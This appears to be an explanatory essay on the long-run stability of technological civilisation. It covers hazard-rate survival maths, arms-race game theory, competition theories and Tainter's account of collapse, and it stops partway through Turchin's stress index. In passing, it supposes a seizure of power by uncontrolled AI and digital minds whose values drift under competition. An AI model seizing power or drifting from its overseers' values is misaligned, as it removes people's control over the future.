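# Can a technological civilisation stay stable as its tools grow more powerful? Competition, collapse and the steady-state society

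## What it means for a technological civilisation to be stable

A technological civilisation is a society that depends on advanced tools and keeps adding to them. It is stable if it can last for centuries or millennia without the growing power of those tools destroying it. People have worried about the fall of societies for as long as they have written history, but the worry about technology took its modern form in the decade after the first nuclear weapons.

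### Two early statements

*Can We Survive Technology?*, published by the mathematician John von Neumann in June 1955, traced the danger to the size of the Earth. Von Neumann was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote the piece for a Fortune magazine series on America in 1980. According to The Free Press, the other contributors mostly foresaw a fabulous future.

His argument starts from the speed that industry had brought through cheaper energy, better control of machines and faster communication. Because human reaction times and habits had not changed, people used this speed to take on larger tasks in the same time rather than finish the old ones sooner. Armies, markets and governments spread over more ground. Until the early twentieth century they still had room to expand, which absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the 1940s their operations were approaching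 the size of the planet. He saw nuclear weapons as only the extreme case, in which a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

He did not think a ban could help. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long, and he estimated that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Because harmful techniques have military value, a country could gain by breaking a ban, so the ban would have to be enforced everywhere. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already settled the disputes that made it necessary. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and that what remained was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

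Forty-five years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted concern from states to individuals. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and guarded information, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need little more than knowledge. Unlike bombs, their products might also copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields because a self-replicating shield against runaway nanomachines could itself turn on the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them.

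The two men disagreed about relinquishment, the remedy that matters most. Joy argued that it can work, citing the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 international convention that banned them. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly ran a large programme for years afterwards. Joy conceded that verification would be harder for technologies with a large commercial market.

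Several of their forecasts failed. Von Neumann thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that governments would be altering the climate at will. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build products atom by atom, was quite likely by about 2020. Neither argument depends on those dates, because both rest on the more general claim that the power to do useful things and the power to do damage grow together.

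### Four things that a society can hold steady

A "stable" society can mean one with a steady population, steady use of energy and materials, a fixed level of technical capability, or lasting political institutions. These can change independently. Japan's population has shrunk since around 2010 while its technology has advanced. Britain uses considerably less energy than it did in 2000, although this is partly because other countries now make more of its goods. Within a single century, Germany went from empire to republic to dictatorship, was divided into two states and was reunified, but it remained an industrial country throughout. After the world wars, von Neumann similarly noticed that industrial life had recovered even, or particularly, in the areas that the fighting had damaged most.

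Fixing a society's technology and institutions would not by itself fix everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagined freezing the whole social and economic setting in its present state. He argued that population would still change, because groups that favour large families would make up a growing share of each generation. He gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious community in which the average woman has nine children and whose numbers have grown although many members leave. Population would eventually press against resources, as Thomas Malthus had predicted in 1798. The example assumes that children go on adopting their parents' views on family size for many generations, which is far from certain.

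A *steady-state society* deliberately holds its population and its use of energy and materials roughly constant. *Technological stasis* is a much stronger demand, because it requires a deliberate halt to new technical capability. A steady-state society could go on inventing vaccines, better batteries and even weapons, since a new pathogen takes very little energy or material to develop.

Individual technologies sometimes stabilise without anyone ordering a halt. According to a Time magazine essay hosted by the Long Now Foundation, the telephone, the car, television and jet travel each changed quickly until buyers came to value reliability over novelty. The essay treats computers and biotechnology as different because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Nobody has yet seen a whole industrial society stabilise in this way.

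### What counts as collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists features whose disappearance marks such a loss, including specialised occupations, central control, monumental building, trade, and a single government over a wide territory. This definition suits archaeology, but it fits less well when a plague kills half the population and government offices stay open, or when a society keeps its government but forgets how to make its tools. Collapse can be defined more broadly, to cover those cases too, as a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's political organisation, population or technical capacity. Anyone who uses this broader definition has to say which of these losses they mean.

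The *fall of a state* is the most common kind of collapse. When the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, many of its citizens suffered greatly, but the population, power stations and nuclear warheads were still there the following year. The *loss of a technology* can happen without the fall of a state. The Byzantine Empire seems to have lost the recipe for Greek fire, its navy's incendiary weapon, before the empire itself fell. A *global breakdown* would destroy governments, trade and technical capacity worldwide within a short period. Survivors might or might not rebuild, whereas *extinction* would leave nobody to do so.

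Many states have fallen, but history has no example of global breakdown or human extinction. Evidence about Rome or the Maya therefore bears directly on how governments fail, but only by analogy on whether a worldwide industrial society could end. An annual risk of one in a thousand would be unusually low for the fall of a government but alarming for human extinction, because a constant risk of that size adds up to about a 63% chance over a thousand years.

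### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year that a civilisation-ending catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Write S(t) for the probability of getting through t years without one. If h is constant, then in every short interval a fixed fraction of the remaining survival probability disappears, so dS/dt = −hS. With S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

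This is the law of radioactive decay, so a civilisation under constant risk has a half-life of 0.693/h. If the hazard rate h is 0.1% a year, or 0.001, then after 1,000 years ht equals 1 and the chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37%. After 10,000 years ht equals 10 and the chance is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000.

| Hazard rate per year | Survival to 100 years | Survival to 1,000 years | Survival to 10,000 years | Half-life |
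|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 690 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,900 years |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 69,000 years |

The bottom row is roughly the ceiling that the philosopher Toby Ord puts on natural extinction risk from asteroids, volcanoes and the like. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, Ord reasons from the 2,000 centuries that humanity has already survived. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 14%; at 1 in 100, it is about two in a billion. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a lower ceiling of one in 870,000 per year, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from data on natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. At that rate, humanity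 has about a 99% chance of surviving natural risks for another 10,000 years, so if extinction is likely on that timescale, the cause will almost certainly be something that people do.

A constant hazard rate is also memoryless, meaning that having survived 5,000 years does not improve the odds of surviving the next thousand. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states formally that the exponential is the only survival curve with this property. In practice nobody knows the rate, and a long record of survival is some evidence that it is low. J. R. Gott used the length of the record alone to forecast, with 95% confidence, that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Roman finds the range too wide to be very informative. He also doubts Gott's premise that the present is an ordinary moment in the species' history, given how fast population and technology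 have changed.

The rate could also be rising. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models Joy's fear using two quantities, the number of actors able to end a civilisation and the yearly probability that a given actor does so. If half of civilisations would fail within 600 years with a fixed number of actors, half would fail within about 190 years if that number grew by 1% a year.

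### Why the rate has to keep falling

If a civilisation faces a constant hazard rate h above zero, its chance of surviving falls towards zero over time, however small h is. Halving h doubles the expected survival time but doesn't change that outcome. To have any chance of lasting forever, a civilisation needs a hazard rate that keeps falling towards zero, fast enough that its chance of survival doesn't also fall to zero.

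*Survival Strategies* (2008) illustrates what counts as a fast enough fall in risk by supposing that each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's. The total future risk then equals that of 1/(1−b) years at the starting level. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its value each year, b is 0.99 and the total equals 100 years at the starting level. The civilisation then has about a 90% chance of surviving for ever.

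A slower decline in the hazard rate may not be enough for long-run survival, even if the rate approaches zero. For example, a rate of 0.001/(1 + t/1000) in year t starts at 0.1%, halves after a thousand years and keeps falling. But the probability of survival is 50% after 1,000 years, 9% after 10,000 and 0.1% after a million, and it tends to zero. If the denominator is squared, the rate falls faster and the probability of survival never drops below 37%. The difference is that cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time, is infinite in the first case and finite in the second. The probability of surviving to year t is S(t) = exp(−∫h dt), where h is the hazard rate and the integral runs from now to year t, so long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it.

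*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests some reasons the rate might fall like this. Institutions and habits of prudence, once in place, might go on protecting later centuries with no more effort. There might also be a limited stock of dangerous inventions, or a ceiling on technology itself, after which no new hazards arrive. Nobody has shown that any of these possibilities is true. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if civilisation survives the present period.

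### State risk and transition risk

Whether a society should develop new technology quickly or wait depends on where the risk comes from. *State risk* comes from remaining at a given level of technology, while *transition risk*, or step risk, comes from developing something new. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

State risk builds up with time. An asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals also carry state risk, since each year on alert is another chance for a crisis or false alarm to set them off. The first atomic test carried the other kind of risk. Joy recounts that physicists had worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Whatever the true figure, the test showed that the atmosphere would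 not ignite, and delaying it by a year would not have increased the danger.

In an interview with Ord, Fitch said that a society should deal with state risks as fast as possible but manage transition risks carefully. The economist Charles Jones compares risky invention to Russian roulette. If each new technology is one pull of the trigger, inventing faster does not change the total number of pulls, but stopping does.

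A reader of an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. In the paper's model, the hazard rate would stay the same and the cumulative risk would keep rising. The reader expected the rate to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. If the hazard rate before the halt is 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe during the halt is 63% if the hazard is all state risk, which continues without new inventions, and close to zero if it is all transition risk, which comes from them.

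Many technologies carry both state risks and transition risks. A laboratory that engineers a new pathogen creates a risk on the day of the experiment, and once the method has spread, there is a continuing risk that somebody will use it. The EA Forum entry suggests that most of the danger lies in transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. Nuclear arsenals weaken this argument, since they are human-made and the danger from them grows the longer they exist.

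The main views differ over facts as much as over values. One is that competition drives technology forward whatever people want, which is true only if societies that hold back lose out to those that press on. Tainter argues that complex societies break down from within, which depends on whether each added layer of organisation takes more resources and solves less. Advocates of a steady-state society argue that only a society that stops expanding can last. They have to show both that expansion runs into hard limits and that a society that stopped could withstand competition from neighbours that didn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping can be more dangerous than growing, which depends largely on how high today's state risk is and whether richer societies spend enough on safety to reduce it. There are also two rival proposals for keeping control. The first is a world authority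 able to enforce its decisions everywhere, which would have to detect dangerous work without becoming a lasting tyranny. The second is to disperse power and build strong defences, which would have to stay ahead of attack even as more people become able to attack.

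## The view that competition pushes technology forward whatever people want

Von Neumann expected bans on dangerous techniques to fail because a country could gain by breaking them. Other writers have turned this into a general theory of history. In their view, groups that adopt a powerful technology outgrow or defeat those that refuse it. Eventually the refusers disappear or change their minds, so what most people wanted at the start makes little difference.

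### The parable of the tribes

The American writer Andrew Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), imagined several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose to. Now suppose one tribe wants to conquer the rest. It wipes out one neighbour and takes the land. It subdues another and remakes that society to serve its purposes. A third tribe flees to poorer country, and the aggressor takes its land. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by copying whatever made the aggressor strong, such as better weapons or tighter organisation. In all four cases, the aggressor's way of life spreads.

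Schmookler thought that selection makes societies more powerful even though people do not care mainly about power. He compared societies to the British moths that grew darker over many generations as coal dust blackened their surroundings. The moths did not seek to be dark, but predators ate the pale ones. Weak societies can likewise live beside strong ones for centuries while selection slowly determines which kind survives. He saw no end to this process, because people can always invent something more powerful. Ancient Rome was strong in its time but could not survive today, even in one of the weaker regions of the world.

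The argument holds only if societies differ enough for selection to favour some over others, and if they interact without any authority above them. Schmookler calls this lack of authority anarchy. In *Better Human Story # 5* (2017) he wrote that any remedy has to reduce and eventually eliminate it.

The parable is difficult to refute. If the peaceful tribes formed a defensive league and beat the aggressor, Schmookler could say that they had imitated the aggressor by organising for war. If a tribe survived unchanged in the mountains, he could call that withdrawal. The claim that rivalry between societies came before new weapons is easier to test, and researchers have tried to do so with Seshat, a database of past societies.

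### Traps without an aggressor

Schmookler's story requires at least one tribe that wants conquest. "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is about bad outcomes that nobody wants. Alexander calls the process behind them Moloch, after a god associated with child sacrifice. When competition is fierce, someone who gives up something else of value for an edge does better, and rivals have to do the same or fail. Once they have all done it, nobody is ahead, and what they gave up is gone.

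One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone buys one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. He gains $299 however many others have disconnected, while every other farm loses $1. If the owners care only about profit, they all disconnect and earn nothing.

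Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that people escape from most such traps. They usually deal with each other many times, so they can punish a cheat later. They also care about their friends and families, and even real prisoners often cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments. People can also foresee a danger such as an approaching asteroid and act to prevent it, which biological evolution cannot do.

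This reply works well for a lake whose owners know one another and can go to court. No court can compel states, and Nintil concedes that Alexander is partly right about arms races. According to the reply, countries are, if anything, moving towards the outcome in which nobody spends on weapons. That now looks too hopeful, since world military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024.

### Two kinds of arms race

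Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, and neither can see what the other is doing. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the state prefers.

| State A | State B | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Stag hunt (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Holds back | Builds | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
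| Builds | Builds | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state would most like to be the only one with the weapon, perhaps because it could then dictate terms. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back.

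The *stag hunt* is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The numbers are the same except that each state now prefers a world without the weapon to being the only one that has it, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and could go off by accident. A therefore does best by doing whatever B does. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average A gets 4p by holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, by building, so holding back is better only if p is above one half.

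If inspectors show each state that the other has built nothing, p rises to nearly 1 and both states in the stag hunt hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A learns from the same inspection only that it can get 4 by building instead of 3 by holding back. A gets 3p by holding back and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, by building. Building is better by one point for every value of p, so A will build no matter what it learns about B.

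Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly distinguishes information problems from commitment problems, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon. A state has a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later want to break. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed a solution for climate treaties in which each country pays a deposit in advance and loses it if it cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any deposit worth more than one point would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did, but both states would have to trust whoever held the money.

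Verification can itself be rigged. In a 2015 programming contest run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, entrants had to write warhead-checking software that looked honest to expert readers but accepted fake warheads. The winning entry accepted an object containing very little fissile material. A state could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept.

Repetition can also end a prisoner's dilemma, as Nintil says, but only if cheating has consequences. Suppose that the states choose again every year and that each would build for ever after catching the other building. Each values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. Holding back for ever is then worth 3/(1 − d). If a state cheats and its rival takes k years to notice, it gets 4 a year for k years and 1 a year afterwards, worth (4 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Cheating brings no gain if dᵏ is at least one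 third. When d is 0.7, this means inspectors have to catch a cheat within three years.

Inspections work here because a threat of retaliation backs them. The threat is useless if a state that has the weapon to itself for one year can permanently disarm its rival. Von Neumann had a similar fear, of a war decided before the other side could find a countermeasure. Much therefore depends on whether states, or the companies now racing to build AI, want to be first or mainly fear being second.

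In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that Alexander's essay does not clearly enough distinguish rivals who would all like to slow their race from rivals who have no interest in any agreement. He imagined groups with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such a group might spread faster by burning resources that others would save, and it would gain nothing by agreeing to stop. Less extreme groups might have an edge because they are willing to lie or exploit people.

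Schmookler's conquering tribe is more like a locust than a frightened state, so its neighbours cannot make themselves safe by showing that they are unarmed. They have to restrain it or keep up with it, and Carlsmith worries that restraining every such rival would take a frightening amount of control.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This is judged against what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have decided deliberately before the competition began. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, because people agreed to them, and competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election.

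His main historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, much as the tribes do in Schmookler's parable. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it. Nintil blames ignorance about diet, but foragers who understood nutrition better still could not have fed as many fighters as a farming village.

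Competition might settle the future in a similar way if technology one day stopped advancing. The practices most competitive at that level of technology could then dominate indefinitely, because no new invention would displace them. Competition might also change what decision-makers value. Assadi imagines digital minds that people can copy and edit, and which evolve towards whatever makes them better workers. By the time anyone could stop the competition, those in charge might want things that earlier generations would have rejected.

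He thinks that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without at least one of three conditions:

- **World government.** A government with a worldwide monopoly on force could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate actors could make and enforce an agreement themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day and policed the system without outside help. Among states, the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a successful example.
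- **Strong defensive advantage.** A society that nobody can conquer can afford to ignore its rivals. Distance once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in this way, because farmers did not yet have the ships to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, then it is at least as likely as their joint absence:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

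Assadi does not put numbers on these. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of never having an effective world government, a 60% chance that coordination also fails without one, and a 50% chance that defence is too weak if both are missing. The lower bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. The calculation leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. If there is a 20% chance that one of those comes first, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 17%.

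The true probability could be higher, because a world government might fail to stop the competition or might not last. Assadi points out that even a government that ruled for a million years would last for only a small fraction of the time that the Earth can support life.

He uses the formula mainly to show how much someone has to believe to dismiss the possibility. To be 99% sure that humanity will choose its future, a person needs the product to be no more than 0.01. That requires being 99% sure that one condition fails, or taking the three in turn and being about 79% sure that each fails.

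The argument's weakest premise is that competition inevitably takes over when all three conditions are missing. Rivals might still preserve most of what they care about through partial agreements and moderately good defences. If competition takes over in only half of the cases without the three conditions, those cases contribute 10.5% rather than 21%.

### Costly practices that persist

Assadi gives some counterexamples himself. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. They could have more energy and less illness from air pollution if they relaxed the rules. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and none of its neighbours has been able to make it reopen them. Assadi also mentions political constitutions and features of the world religions that have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit.

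These examples count against the strong claim that competition overrides whatever people want. They count less against the weaker claim that it does so eventually. The nuclear example is also open to dispute, because reactors have become expensive to build in many countries, and a country that restricts them may give up less than it appears to.

Assadi offers two reasons why such freedom might be temporary. First, most people now live far above subsistence, which lets societies waste some of their wealth on things they happen to like. If growth reaches a limit and population catches up, they will have less to spare. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that selection has had little time to weed out institutions badly suited to any one stage. If technology slowed down, selection would have more time to work.

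Both reasons depend on conditions that may be centuries away. The first also assumes that population would start growing again, although birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. For the next few centuries, the present surplus could give societies considerable freedom to refuse a technology, as long as refusing it does not leave them open to conquest. Nuclear power is therefore much easier to give up than nuclear weapons.

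### Selection on a single planet

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) apply a similar argument to the environment in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They propose that selection between groups has favoured those that were larger and exploited their surroundings more. An invention such as irrigation or the whaling ship lets a group take more from nature. The group grows, and the invention spreads with it. Rules for managing the resource tend to come later, as limits on whaling did. By the paper's estimate, human groups have become about a hundred million times larger over the course of human evolution.

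Selection can also favour restraint. If many villages each control their own fishery, the ones that overfish will decline, and the careful ones will prosper and attract imitators. The same could happen with the atmosphere or the oceans only if there were many global societies, each with its own planet. There is only one planet, so no careful rival can replace a careless global society, and the nations and companies within that society can gain by taking more than their share. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem.

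In their account, people can manage a shared resource only if their institutions cover the whole resource and they cooperate as much as managing it requires. To clean up a lake, the people on its shore have to stop polluting it. Saving groundwater is harder, because farmers may have to give up part of their living. In models where selection produces such behaviour, each group must also be able to control its resources locally. No group can control a global resource this way, so people would have to build global institutions deliberately, even though selection works against this. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Paris Agreement on climate show that they can at least begin to do so.

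The evidence for the theory is still thin, and Waring and colleagues call the theory new and untested. They show that carbon emissions per person are higher in countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. Among large companies, those with more revenue also emit more. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that high emissions help a country to outlast its rivals. Rich countries may emit more simply because they can afford more energy.

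Selection among states is also slow. The paper counts about 200 nations, with a generation lasting about 250 years, compared with 300 million companies that last under 20 years on average. A thousand years is only four generations of states, so most change among them over that period would have to come from imitation rather than from the death of the less competitive ones. Leaders can think about the consequences when they decide what to imitate, and Waring and colleagues acknowledge that existing models leave out this kind of foresight.

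### From competition to collapse

Competition could drive technology forward for thousands of years without ending civilisation. In Schmookler's parable, individual tribes fall all the time while the tribes as a whole become more powerful. Farming made many people's lives worse, but farming societies were larger and harder to destroy than the ones they replaced. Assadi's evolutionary future also assumes a civilisation that has survived.

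Waring and colleagues describe a path that does end in collapse. Groups begin by refusing to cooperate over the global environment, then compete directly for resources and finally fight. War favours aggressive groups and more destructive weapons, so each war makes the next one worse. The result could be ecological collapse and a large loss of population fairly soon, or extinction in the very distant future. They say there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic this path is.

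To argue that competition leads to collapse, one must also assume that the harm technology can do grows with its power, and faster than people's ability to prevent it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology would make devastation almost certain under today's weak global governance, is a strong version of this assumption.

The logic of the fish farms gives some reason to believe this view. Suppose that each of 100 states can adopt a technology that makes it stronger but adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly risk of a global catastrophe. A government might well accept such a small risk to gain an advantage over its rivals. If all 100 do, they add 0.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not within a thousand years. Selection cannot correct the error afterwards, because the catastrophe would destroy the cautious states along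 with the reckless ones.

Competition also rewards some kinds of protection. A state with good vaccines and clean water has healthier workers and soldiers, and its rivals have reason to copy it. Protection is more likely to fall short where its benefits go mostly to other countries.

There has been no nuclear war in the 80 or so years since 1945, although the weapons became far more powerful and nine countries now have them. That record is too short to show whether the annual risk is low. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year throughout, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been 92%. At 1% a year it would still have been 45%, so avoiding war for that long would not be very surprising even at the higher rate.

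## The view that complex societies break down from within

In Schmookler's parable, a tribe falls because a stronger neighbour defeats it. Other scholars think a society has often been weakening for generations by the time an enemy arrives. Joseph Tainter blames the increasing resources needed to keep a society organised. Peter Turchin blames population growth and rivalry within the elite, and Luke Kemp blames inequality. When they write about past collapses, they mainly mean a loss of political organisation.

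### The rising cost of solving problems

Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, treats a society as an organisation for solving problems. When harvests fail or raiders attack, it adds a canal, a granary, a tax office or another legion. Each addition makes the society more complex and takes food, labour or money to maintain. People usually try the solutions that need few resources and work well first, so later ones need more and achieve less. Often they only restore normal conditions, as when a state doubles its army to hold the same border.

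Suppose that an empire's protection is worth 30 sacks of grain a year to a farmer, who pays 10 sacks in tax. He is 20 sacks better off inside the empire. Three new enemies then appear in turn, and the cost of fighting each adds 7 sacks to the tax. He is no safer than before, but he now pays 31 sacks and would be slightly better off if the empire collapsed. Farmers like him may hide from the tax collector or refuse to fight an invader. The empire has meanwhile spent its reserves, so a drought it would once have survived can destroy it.

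Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. After seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, Rome stopped taxing its own citizens, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state's budget. But Rome could take a kingdom's savings only once, and then had to garrison the territory for centuries. Expansion largely ended under Augustus, the first emperor. His successors had to pay the army mainly from taxes on farming, which were enough in ordinary years but not during major wars.

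Emperors made up the difference by putting less silver in the coins. Tainter (2006) reports in *Social complexity and sustainability* that Nero cut the silver in the denarius from 98% to 93% in AD 64. By the 260s, the coin that had largely replaced it was less than 5% silver. Prices rose in response, and a measure of wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301.

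After fifty years of invasions and civil wars, the emperors Diocletian and Constantine rebuilt the Roman state around 300 with a much larger civil service and roughly twice as many soldiers as in 235. Landowners owed tax on their fields even if no one farmed them, and if they fled, officials could make the neighbours pay. By the fifth century, up to half the farmland in some African provinces lay abandoned. Miners in the Balkans went over to the invading Visigoths in 378. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay deposed the last western emperor.

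A plague that began around AD 165 killed between a quarter and a third of the people in some parts of the Roman Empire. The loss of so many taxpayers and recruits might explain much of Rome's decline without any general law of diminishing returns. Tainter replies that complex societies routinely recover from disasters, and that Roman taxes left peasants too poor to raise large families. But he concedes that no ancient society kept the records needed to measure its returns on complexity. Without such records, historians can too easily assume that any state that fell must have had declining returns.

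The eastern half of the Roman Empire, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, survived by simplifying. In the seventh century, after Arab armies had taken its richest provinces, it halved its soldiers' pay and gave them land to support themselves. It also merged provincial government into the army. The empire nearly doubled in size after 840. Tainter regards such deliberate simplification as very rare.

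### Why a failing state may not collapse alone

Tainter argues that a society can collapse only if no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. When a state fails among equals, one of them absorbs its land and people, who go on paying taxes to a different government, and little complexity is lost. Because each state must also match its rivals' spending, however poor the returns, a whole cluster of states can exhaust itself and collapse at about the same time. He thinks this happened to the Maya cities and to Mycenaean Greece.

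Complex states now cover nearly all the land on Earth. If one begins to fail, a neighbour may absorb it, an ally or international lender may rescue it, or its citizens may have to keep paying to support it. Competition thus keeps societies from collapsing while using up their reserves. Tainter concluded that "collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global."

Somalia fits this rule poorly. Its central government fell in 1991, three years after his book came out, and the country had no effective national government for more than a decade, yet no neighbour absorbed it. The rule may hold only for countries that others would find worth governing, which would still include most large industrial states.

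### A model with too many administrators

In *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024) turned the theory into a computer simulation. It has 400 nodes, each representing something long-lived such as a family line, and random links join about 2% of the possible pairs. All the nodes start as labourers, who produce energy. At each step a random shock reduces the energy source, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.

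If energy per node falls below a set minimum, one well-connected labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves, but they make the labourers linked to them more productive. A labourer who already has one administrator gains nothing from a second. Total output is

E = R(L^0.75 + 1.05 × C^0.75)

where R is the energy source after the shock, L is the number of labourers without an administrator, and C is the number with at least one. The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the size of either group less than doubles its output. The paper also gives an approximate formula for L and C. Together, the two formulas give these outputs when there is no shock:

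| Administrators | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 115% |
| 50 | 110% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 300 | 37% |
| 400 | 0% |

The first administrators reach many labourers who had no administrator, but later ones mostly reach labourers who already have one. Every appointment also removes a labourer from production. As output falls, shortages become more frequent and lead to more appointments. In the basic model, administrators never become labourers again, so eventually all 400 nodes are administrators and nobody produces anything.

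Some of the early rise comes from splitting the workforce into two groups. In this formula, the split raises output even if administrators are useless, because diminishing returns are weaker in smaller groups. With 20 administrators who added nothing to productivity, output would still be 113% of its starting level.

The society can avoid collapse if nodes also switch roles at random. When each node's probability of switching is above 1 in 400 per step, or one node per step on average, enough administrators return to work to keep the society going. In a run with a 2% probability, the society still existed after 5,000 steps, but slightly more than half its nodes were administrators and it produced only about half the energy it needed.

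Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that without switching, collapse is built into the model. They defend this by arguing that societies seldom shed complexity once they have it. Byzantium did shed complexity when it turned soldiers into farmers, and it fared far better than the simulated society.

### Wages, elites and the state's finances

Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, built on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone to develop *structural-demographic theory*. According to the theory, the population of a peaceful farming society grows until land becomes scarce. Workers then compete for jobs and tenancies, so wages fall and rents rise. Landowners prosper, and the number of wealthy and educated families grows faster than the number of positions for their children. Those who miss out are more dangerous than hungry peasants because they have money, education and followers.

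The state needs more money for its army and for jobs that keep the elite loyal. But the poor have little left to tax, and the rich resist paying. When the state runs out of money, rival elites can lead discontented people against it. War, disease and hardship then reduce the population and the size of the elite, wages recover, and growth resumes. In farming societies the cycle usually takes two to three centuries.

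England before its civil war fits the pattern well. Its population grew from about 2.8 million in 1541 to about 5 million in 1641, while the buying power of wages fell sharply. The universities produced more graduates than the church and government could employ, and the Crown raised money by selling titles. In 1640 Charles I had to summon Parliament because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. By 1642 the elite had split into two armed camps. England kept its technology and most of its people when the state broke down.

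Turchin combines the pressures into a political stress index:

Ψ = M × E × F

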